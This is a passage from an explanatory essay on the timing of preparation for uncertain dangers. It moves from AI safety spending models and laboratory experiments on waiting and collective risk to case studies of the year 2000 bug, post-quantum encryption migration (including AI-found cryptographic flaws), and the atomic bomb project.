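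Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He later drew most of the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible, and looked for a spending schedule that does well across many such draws. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% of the fund a year, and the best plan with a single change in 2030 was about 8% a year before and 6% after. These rates are still higher than donors were spending, but far below the 35% in the most urgent case. Cook cautioned that he had used few samples.

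Some guesses concern whether safety work helps at all. A reader of the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) asked how much risk reduction per dollar the estimate assumed, and added that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. In Jones's simulations, spending can be useless but not harmful. If there were a one in four chance that the first dollar increased the danger by as much as it would otherwise have reduced it, the expected benefit would halve. In Jones's main case, the first dollar would then buy about $2.10 worth of safety instead of $4.20.

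Even choosing inputs at random involves a guess about how likely each value is. Jones treats every initial danger between 0 and 2% as equally likely. With his other inputs at their main values, the danger then falls below the 0.24% needed to justify any spending in only 12% of cases. Someone who isn't sure of the danger even to within a factor of ten might instead treat 0.01% to 0.1% as just as likely as 0.1% to 1%. On that assumption, with a range of 0.01% to 2%, the danger is too small to justify spending in about 60% of cases. Someone with no idea how large the danger is could make either assumption, and the choice would greatly change the case for spending in Jones's model.

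## Laboratory experiments on waiting and on shared danger

The models so far calculate the best time to act, but people judging the timing without the mathematics may act sooner or later. Economists and psychologists have measured the difference by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the problem. In some experiments each person decides alone when to invest, and in others a group has to pay to avert a loss that would hit all its members.

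### Waiting alone

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, based a computer game on the option-value rule. The final version came out in 2009 as *Learning to wait*. They recruited 69 undergraduates in California and gave each 80 chances to invest. In each round a project cost between 50 and 110 points. Its value started at the cost, then rose or fell by a fixed percentage five times a second. Students could click a button to earn the current value minus the cost, but the chance could vanish at any moment, and if it vanished before they clicked, they earned nothing. The chance lasted about half a minute on average in some versions and just over a minute in others. Average earnings ranged from $9 to $27, depending on the version.

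The best plan was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a margin that differed between the four versions. Each student played only one.

| Best margin over cost | Average margin, first 20 rounds | Average margin, last 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% |

These averages allow for the 56% of rounds in which the chance vanished before the student invested.

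At first the students invested too early in every version, and they were furthest from the best margin where waiting was most valuable. With practice they waited longer. In the last version their average margin ended up almost exactly right, but individual margins varied about four times as much as at the start, so the average describes few of the students. Waiting for too high a margin lost a student very little in that version, so investing too early was the worse mistake.

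The students learned from their errors because they could watch where the value went after they clicked. Those who had invested too soon tended to require a higher margin before investing in the next round, and those who had lost the chance tended to require a lower one. A government preparing for a technology that arrives once gets no such feedback, so the first rounds are a better guide to its behaviour than the last. If it behaves like an unpractised student, it will spend too soon, so a strong feeling that it should act now is weak evidence that it should.

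Oprea and colleagues told their students how likely the opportunity was to vanish. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, gave theirs less information about this. In their experiment, 76 students at Tilburg University played 30 rounds of a game in which a project cost €10 and its value started at €9.80 and grew by about 3% a second. Half of the projects were fragile, with a 10% chance of vanishing each second, and half were sturdy, with a 5% chance. The students couldn't see which kind they had, but the longer a project survived, the more likely it was to be sturdy. That probability rose from 50% at the start to 63% after ten seconds. The researchers paid each student for one round chosen at random, and average earnings were €9.10.

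| Chance of vanishing each second | What students knew about the odds | Predicted value at investment | Average observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% or 10% | Even | €19.32 | €13.61 |
| 4% or 11% | Even | €30.53 | €15.48 |
| 5% or 10% | Between 20% and 80% | — | €13.83 |
| 5% or 10% | Nothing | €14.29 | €15.14 |

The predictions assume that people are indifferent to risk. The prediction in the last row also assumes that people who don't know the odds expect the worst, which here means expecting every project to be fragile.

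Widening the gap between fragile and sturdy projects made students wait longer, as the theory predicts, because they then learn more from surviving about which kind they have. Hiding the odds completely also made them wait longer, although people who expect the worst should hurry. Hiding the odds only partly, as in the third row, made no clear difference. Della Seta and colleagues suggest that people with only vague expectations may give more weight to new evidence, and in this game each second a project survived was evidence that it was sturdy. Someone with no idea how long is left to prepare might likewise find each quiet year reassuring.

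Students who knew the odds invested much earlier than predicted, and practice didn't change this. Investing early may not have been a mistake, because if people have a typical dislike of risk, the predictions in the first two rows fall to €13.94 and €15.68, close to what the students did. Oprea and colleagues, by contrast, calculated that dislike of risk could explain little of the early investing in their game.

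### Waiting against rivals

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) added competitors. Its 72 students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, then 10 more alone. The investment's value started at 50 points, and each student had a private cost between 50 and 80. In the group rounds, only the first student to invest earned anything. The students earned $19.56 on average.

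A student with a cost of 60 who plays alone should wait until the value reaches about 90 in one version of the game and 108 in the other. Against two rivals, the equilibrium is to invest at no more than 67 in either version. The students came close to this pattern. When they played alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 in the first version and 87 in the second, which was mostly too early. Against rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions. Changes that made waiting more valuable had a large effect on when students invested if they played alone, but no detectable effect if they had rivals. The player with the lowest cost got the project about 80% of the time.

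With practice, students invested earlier in the competitive rounds, the opposite of what happened in the solitary game. At first they invested when the value was about 7 or 8 points above their cost, which is an equilibrium if everyone uses a fixed markup. The markup then fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, and by the 25th round the fitted trend had reached 4.4 points in one version and 2.7 in the other. The best fixed markup against the other students' actual behaviour was 7.5, so they ended up investing too early even for their own good.

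Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) report that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest. They tested the harshest kind of rivalry, in which the first to invest takes everything. Companies racing to release a product may face similar rivalry, but a government funding safety research that everyone can read does not.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

People who share a danger tend to make the reverse mistake and do too little. The standard experiment is the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Thirty groups of six students played it. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't paid. If it didn't, there was a known chance that all six would lose everything they had left.

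Each player's fair share of the target was €20, half of their money. The table compares what each player could expect to keep if everyone paid that share or if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

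The ten groups that failed at a 10% risk were better off keeping their money, because the risk was below this game's threshold of 50%, so their failure doesn't suggest recklessness. At a 90% risk, however, half of the groups failed to make a payment that would have left each member with five times as much on average. Paying is not a dominant strategy even at 90%, because a player who expects the others to pay nothing can't save the group alone.

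Later researchers have used the game many times. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version as a baseline for groups with unequal wealth. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025), groups did rather better. They contributed 122 tokens on average towards a target of 120, though some groups may still have failed, and adding a risk unrelated to the target hardly changed the average. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players were then less likely to give up after their group had fallen behind, but committed free-riders were unaffected.

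### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how much players knew about the target. The players were 500 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 on average, so a group had to buy all its cheap chips and about half of its expensive ones. The students announced how much they intended to contribute, then decided once how many chips to buy.

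Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A member who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, because the chip costs €1 and pays its buyer five cents. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, holding one back raises the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the member should buy the chip. If the range is 20 chips, the expected loss is only 75 cents, and a selfish member will hold the chip back. Full protection is no longer an equilibrium once the range exceeds 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

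| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of being safe, at 7%.

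The players as a group should have responded to the uncertainty by buying more chips. In the version with the most uncertainty, each player would have lost €1 if everyone bought every chip, and €15 if nobody bought any. Yet most players bought either nothing or only the ten cheap chips. So uncertainty can strengthen a group's case for preparing while weakening each party's incentive to do it.

Not knowing how much protection is enough undermines cooperation, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that people cooperate just as well when they don't know how large the loss will be. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows the difficulty of making AI safe even to within a factor of ten, a far wider range than any in this experiment. If several countries or companies have to share that work, and anything short of a certain amount fails, the experiment suggests that they will do much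 too little.

### Warnings that come halfway

Barrett and Dannenberg thought cooperation might recover if better science narrowed the range, though they cautioned that early warnings tend to arrive late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this idea on 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played a ten-round game much like Milinski's, in which players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

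Telling groups that the target lay between $84 and $156 had no effect, but telling them it lay between $108 and $132 raised contributions sharply. Groups given the narrower range were more than twice as likely to avoid the loss as groups that got no warning. But each version had only ten groups, and the improvement in success could have been due to luck.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later, larger experiment by the same team, Hurlstone, White and Newell. They recruited 750 people online to play in groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens worth 50 pence each. Halfway through, some groups received a less welcome warning than in the earlier experiment. They learned that the target was both more certain and higher than they had thought.

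| What groups knew about the target | Groups that contributed at least 150 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 from the start | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 after five rounds | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 after five rounds | 36% |

The warned groups contributed much more in the second half than groups that had faced the high, uncertain target all along, but most still fell short. A player could give at most 4 tokens a round, so a group could add no more than 100 in the last five rounds. A group that had followed the best joint plan for the original range would have contributed about 60 tokens before those rounds. To be sure of reaching a target between 145 and 155, it needed another 95, so nearly everyone had to give the maximum every round. The limit per round works like a long lead time, because a group that starts late can't catch up just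 by being willing to spend more.

Groups that faced the uncertain high target from the beginning did no better, so lateness wasn't the only obstacle. Even with a known target of 150, more than a third of groups failed, while every group with a known target of 100 succeeded. Shared preparation can evidently fail just because it requires a lot from everyone.

Uncertainty about the target didn't always reduce contributions either. Groups whose target was somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as those with a target of exactly 100. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that under this uncertainty a group acting as one should raise its contribution from 100 to 119 tokens, while selfish players should cut theirs to 66. The groups in the experiment behaved more like a group acting as one. The researchers think the range was too narrow to reduce contributions as uncertainty had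 in earlier repeated games, including their own, where the target could be anything from $0 to $240.

In nearly every version of the experiment, players' pledges before the sixth round predicted how much their group finally contributed, but their pledges before the first round did not. Early payments can still set a pattern that is hard to break. In an experiment described by Hurlstone and colleagues (2025), software made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. When the players took over, the rich kept paying much less unless the group could exchange new pledges. In another experiment, Milinski's team added a halfway target, which modestly raised the chance of reaching the final target. Both findings favour commitments that people revise as they learn more, rather than a single promise at the start.

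### Small stakes and known rules

In all these experiments, people played for small sums, and most games ended within minutes. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) ran for 28 days with one round a day, but participants faced a new group and a new danger each day, so nobody had to sustain an effort for a distant benefit. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (2025), players at least didn't know how many rounds there would be.

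The subjects were mostly students, though the 750 people in the online experiment were aged 18 to 79, with an average age of 40. Della Seta and colleagues cite a study of professional traders whose choices also fitted the theory of waiting. None of these people was in the position of a minister who spends taxpayers' money on a danger that may arrive after the next election. Such a minister has less reason to act early than a student who will collect the reward within the hour.

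Players also knew far more than anyone knows about a transformative technology. The researchers told them what a failure would cost them and, in most versions, the odds. In most of the collective games, players knew when the outcome would be decided, whereas a technology may never arrive. Milinski's version with a 10% risk is the nearest equivalent, and the groups in it were right not to pay.

The collective games are also a poor test of when to pay. A euro in the tenth round of Milinski's game counts as much as a euro in the first, so a group that pays late loses nothing unless it hits the limit on contributions per round. In the simulation by Abou Chakra and colleagues, early money reduced the danger in every later round. An experiment would come closer to the choice between early and late preparation if real people faced that rule and could also learn by waiting that the danger was smaller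 than they feared.

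## Three past preparations: the year 2000 bug, quantum computers and the atomic bomb

The players in these experiments risked a few euros, while governments and companies have spent billions on preparations. They knew exactly when the year 2000 bug would cause failures, but they don't know when, or whether, anyone will build a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb because they feared that an enemy was building one, though it might not have been. The questions in each case are what preparing cost, what people would have learned by waiting, whether a late response could have worked, what others did, and whether an early start was dominant or only a good bet.

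### The year 2000 bug

From the 1960s, programmers saved scarce computer storage by writing years with two digits, so 1998 became 98. Few expected their programs to still be in use in 2000, when many computers would read 00 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes how payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin calculated in January 2000 that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old and stopped the parents' family subsidy. The main fear was that thousands of unrelated systems, from banks to power stations, would fail on the same day.

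Nobody counted the spending reliably. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business, roughly 1% of a year's GDP. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put spending in the rest of the world at another $100 billion, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). Other estimates of the world total ran as high as $500 billion, which the Senate committee traced to a *Newsweek* journalist.

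Although everyone knew when the year 2000 bug would strike, people who waited learned a great deal about the cost of repairs and the risk of failure. In 1996, repairs to business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push that above $4 by 1998. The cost instead fell to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, because automatic tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters also expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests near the end of 1999 suggested that only 0.001% would.

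These savings were possible because other people had already written the tools and tested the chips. If every country had waited for cheap tools, no such tools would have existed. A late start was therefore attractive to one country partly because others started early, as in the shared-protection game.

Some countries did start late. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy around the new year. The Cooperation Center compared national spending in 1999, using telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computer systems a country had.

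| | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Across 50 countries, the figure ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The table probably understates how much more the United States did, because the country had been spending since 1995. Dividing its full $100 billion by the same number of lines gives about $580. Yet Italy came through the new year about as smoothly as the United States.

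### Success or overspending?

The Australian economist John Quiggin predicted beforehand that little would go wrong. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted, because countries, schools and small firms that had done little to prepare had no serious trouble either. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, argues that the repairs prevented a disaster.

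The quiet January of 2000 can't settle whether the bug was a serious threat. Suppose someone initially thinks a serious threat and a minor one were equally likely. If the threat was serious, the repairs had perhaps a 90% chance of producing a quiet January in the United States. If it was minor, the chance of a quiet January was perhaps 99%. Because a quiet January was likely either way, it should raise their probability that the threat was minor only from 50% to 52%.

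Places that hadn't prepared are more informative. Suppose a quiet January there had a 20% chance if the threat was serious and a 95% chance if it was minor. Seeing one would raise the probability of a minor threat from 50% to 83%. Researchers therefore want an unprepared comparison group, but the late starters were a poor one. Manufacturers had already corrected much of the software and equipment they used, multinational companies had repaired their local branches, and some organisations had turned their clocks back or put extra staff on duty. If these measures raised the chance of a quiet January under a serious threat from 20% to 60%, seeing one would raise the probability of a minor threat to only 61%.

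Quiggin replies that Australia should then have relied on other people's repairs too. That is a good argument for a small country, but not for the whole world. He also points out that if the danger lay in millions of individual devices, as officials had claimed, borrowed knowledge shouldn't have been enough to avert it. The tests of embedded chips support this point.

Nobody arranged a proper comparison, which would have needed similar organisations, some repairing their systems and others not, with no help passing between them. Australia spent A$12 billion by an official estimate, and Quiggin complains that the 17-page report it produced afterwards did not compare costs and benefits.

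Better evidence comes from organisations that set their clocks forward before making repairs. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. In a similar test at a Chrysler plant in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, about 83 used dates and only three or so of those had a fault. Such tests show what would have gone wrong without repairs, but not how much harm it would have done, because staff can often restart a machine or set its date by hand.

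### Fixing things when they fail

Quiggin's alternative was to repair the critical systems in advance and fix the others only if they failed. He argues that by mid-1999 the evidence clearly favoured this. Many organisations had already begun using dates in 2000 for their accounts, and the consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999. Since no critical failures were reported that year, he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

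This is slightly too strong. If failures occur independently, then at the usual 95% standard, seeing none in 1999 is consistent with an average of up to three in that year, and so five or six later. People most feared failures that would not be independent. But a year without trouble was still good evidence against the worst predictions.

Fixing things when they fail also requires someone to notice the failure. From January 2000, software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for the risk of Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected births. Repairs also caused failures. The Pentagon lost two and a half hours of satellite intelligence on New Year's Eve because of a faulty repair. An Australian utility that replaced its systems in a hurry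 could no longer send out accurate bills, ran out of money and needed the state government to rescue it.

Some of the spending had side benefits. Many organisations made the first complete list of their computer systems and scrapped those they didn't need. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, a study of America's 1,000 largest companies, finds that those that spent more on the bug tended to rise in value. This suggests the money wasn't simply lost, though well-run companies may have both spent more and grown faster. Some of the spending also just brought forward purchases companies would have made later.

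Quiggin attributes the scale of the effort to officials' desire to avoid blame. An official who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. One who recommended waiting would have saved some money but risked a lawsuit if anything failed. Repairing everything could therefore be the best choice for the official even if it was not the best choice for the country.

For the economy as a whole, early preparation was not dominant. Organisations knew when the bug would strike but not how severe it would be, and wherever it was harmless, those that checked everything did worse than those that waited. The $100 billion the United States spent was justified only if it removed roughly a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss that would have remained after cheaper repairs to critical systems. For air traffic control or a bank's central records, early repairs were an excellent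 bet. Quiggin and Thomas agree about such systems but disagree about the fax machines and microwave ovens. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin reports that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Quantum computers and stored secrets

Most secure communication over the internet has depended on two families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. Both use mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody has built such a computer, but in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements meant to resist one, including ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

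Waiting until a quantum computer can break today's encryption would be too late to protect some secrets. A spy agency can copy encrypted messages now, store them, and decrypt them once it has such a computer. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that America's National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already doing it. New encryption protects only the messages sent with it, so it can't protect those already copied.

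The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test, known as Mosca's inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until the machine exists. There is a problem if

***x* + *y* > *z***

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption, and expects that in 15 years a quantum computer will be able to break its current encryption. Since 10 + 8 is more than 15, the hospital is already late. Any record it sends after year 5 will still be sensitive when the computer arrives, and the migration will not finish until year 8. A spy who copies the hospital's traffic will therefore be able to read three years' worth of sensitive records, or six years' worth if the hospital starts migrating three years later.

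Nobody knows *z*, so the hospital has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the machine is equally likely to arrive in 10 years, in 20 years, in 30 years or never.

| Years of records exposed | Machine in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years | Never | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start migrating now | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Start in five years | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Waiting doubles the expected exposure. But if the machine never arrives, the hospital that started now will have migrated unnecessarily, so starting early isn't a dominant strategy. The test's result also depends on the data. A password that changes every month has an *x* of almost zero, as do most digital signatures, because a forger needs a working machine while people still trust the old scheme. For both, it is enough to finish migrating before the machine arrives.

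### Costs, deadlines and a shrinking machine

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal agencies' systems to post-quantum cryptography, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is somewhat less than the federal government spent on the year 2000 bug, even before allowing for inflation. NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (NIST IR 8547, 2024) would forbid today's public-key methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also set 2035 as the date to finish, with the most important systems done by 2031. New equipment for American national security systems generally has to support post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027.

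Both ends of a connection need the new encryption, so one party's effort achieves little until others join in, as they now have. More than half the traffic handled by the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The G7 governments have also agreed on joint recommendations, which the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published in *G7 Cybersecurity Working Group Statement on preparing for a post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026).

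Meanwhile, researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. They measure its size in physical qubits, the quantum version of bits. Qubits make frequent errors, so a reliable calculation requires a great many of them.

| Estimate | Encryption it would break | Physical qubits | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
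| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026 ("Pinnacle" design) | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The last row comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which assumes a kind of qubit that suppresses one type of error. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports another 2026 estimate, for qubits made from single atoms, that goes as low as 10,000. These numbers exaggerate the progress because the lowest ones assume hardware that is harder to build. The Pinnacle design, for example, needs each qubit to connect to ten others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the source of the March estimate, considers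 a simpler machine with half a million qubits more feasible. On comparable hardware, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell about twentyfold in six years.

Outsiders may not see the next improvement coming. The researchers behind the March estimate withheld their design and published only a mathematical proof that it has the properties they described, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). An independent team published a comparable design openly in June. A government that built a quantum computer to read other countries' messages would have good reason to keep it secret, so there could be no warning.

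### When the new lock is weaker than the old one

People who waited also avoided some bad replacements. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key in a weekend on a laptop for Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition for signatures. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for exchanging keys, with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop, according to the security company QNu Labs.

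People who had replaced elliptic curves with SIKE alone would have been worse off if a quantum computer never came, because anyone with a laptop could have read their messages. If one did come, they would have been no better off. So in this case, waiting dominated preparing early.

A simple way to avoid this mistake is to combine the new algorithm with an older one. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE in 2019, pairing it with an elliptic curve so that an attacker would have had to break both. A hybrid takes slightly more computing and adds some complexity, but is otherwise at least as safe as either part alone. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objects to "throwing away a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation" in debates over how to use ML-KEM. Germany's cybersecurity agency also recommends hybrids for exchanging keys, although the older half gives no protection against a quantum computer.

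In 2026 AI began to find weaknesses of this kind. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) records that in July, Claude models found flaws in candidates for the new encryption and in reduced versions of AES, a widely used cipher. None of these flaws compromised a system in use. But according to the security company Keyfactor, the attack on HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, effectively halved the length of its secret key, and its designers withdrew it. QNu Labs puts the computing cost of the research at roughly $100,000 and notes that the person running the model did not specialize in this kind of mathematics.

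Anthropic published a more important result on 30 November. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, with extra algebraic structure that the designers added to make the encryption efficient. In their own analysis, which the cr.yp.to blog quoted in June, the designers had noted that the best attacks then known did not use this structure, but the new attack does.

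The attack doesn't break either standard. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, explains why. The computation the attack needs grows fairly slowly with the lattice's degree but extremely fast with its rank. The standards keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank for more security. A group of 21 cryptographers who reviewed the work estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. In Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an MIT cryptographer says the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

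The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less reassured. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a rank of only 2, so its protection from this attack comes mostly from one enormous constant in the amount of computation required, and researchers have often found ways to shrink such constants. Anthropic also has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. The reviewers think improvements to the attack are plausible, though these may not reduce the computation needed to attack the actual standards.

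The reviewers nevertheless advised against delaying the migration, and two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed it up. A quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer operations than this attack would need against the new one, so waiting leaves people with the weaker protection. According to Sabin, the NSA issued its advice after private warnings from AI companies. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials see no immediate threat, and that they also want systems that let operators quickly replace one encryption method with another.

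That ability is the closest thing to a no-regret measure here, because it is useful whenever a method is broken, whether by a quantum computer, an AI model or a mathematician. The full migration is a good bet for anyone with secrets that must last for decades, but a shop protecting this week's discount codes can wait for its suppliers to update its software.

### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. By the following summer the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, was worried that Germany would use the discovery to make a bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The letter warned that very powerful bombs might be possible, that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. Roosevelt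 appointed a committee with a first budget of $6,000.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. This made the danger look much closer. In a memorandum to the British government, they admitted that they had no evidence of a German project, but warned that Germany might well be building such a bomb because the theory was public. They thought that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that the best defence would be the threat of an equivalent bomb. Separating the uranium would take months at the very least, so they argued that it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb. They were comparing lead time with warning time, without claiming that a German bomb was likely.

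Their estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh around 50 kilograms to explode. If they had calculated the correct figure, they might have dismissed the bomb as impractical, as other physicists had. So the case for starting early rested partly on a mistake that further work would have corrected.

Britain set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check whether a bomb was feasible. The committee concluded in July 1941 that it was, with about 25 pounds of uranium-235, and that it could be ready by the end of 1943. It added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without so decisive a weapon unless the whole world disarmed. This argument from side benefits has nothing to do with Germany. The report almost had no effect in Washington. When the physicist Mark Oliphant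 flew there in August to ask why nobody had responded, he found that the chairman of the American committee had locked the British papers in his safe. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October, and full-scale construction followed in stages during 1942.

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion. That was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, but hundreds of thousands of times the committee's first budget. More than 90% went on building factories and making the explosive material. The first test took place in July 1945, a year and a half later than MAUD had predicted and two months after Germany surrendered. A government that had waited for proof of a German bomb would have needed about three years to build its own, even with an all-out effort.

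### A rival who wasn't racing

Germany began research on uranium in 1939, before the United States had done anything substantial. But early in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor but never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

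The Allies learned this slowly. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wasn't convinced. In November 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. By then the Americans had built most of their factories. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined only because of the German threat. He left at the end of the year, but almost nobody followed him.

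Whether an early start was right depends on what the bomb was for. In the rivalry game described earlier, building was dominant partly because a country that armed alone gained 2. If the Allies wanted only to deter Germany, they would lose 1 by building, whatever Germany did. By not building, they would lose 3 if Germany got a bomb and nothing if it didn't. Building is then no longer dominant, and is the better choice only if the chance of a German bomb is above a third. In 1941, a government that knew German physicists were at work but knew almost nothing about their progress could reasonably have put the chance that high, though it might have been wrong.

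This reasoning also explains why the work might continue after the fear had faded. If nine-tenths of the money has already been spent, finishing costs only 0.1, and the threshold falls from a third to a thirtieth. Even a government interested only in deterrence would carry on until it was fairly sure that Germany had nothing. But by May 1945 the Allies had captured the German physicists and their uranium, so the probability of a German bomb was practically zero, and deterring Germany could no longer justify the remaining cost, however small.

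The atomic bomb project continued after its original purpose had disappeared for several reasons. The United States was still at war with Japan, and its planners had considered Japan a target since at least May 1943, when a committee discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk. Some officials expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. Rotblat later wrote that many of his colleagues were simply curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives. A project that had employed more than 100,000 people at its peak was also hard to stop.

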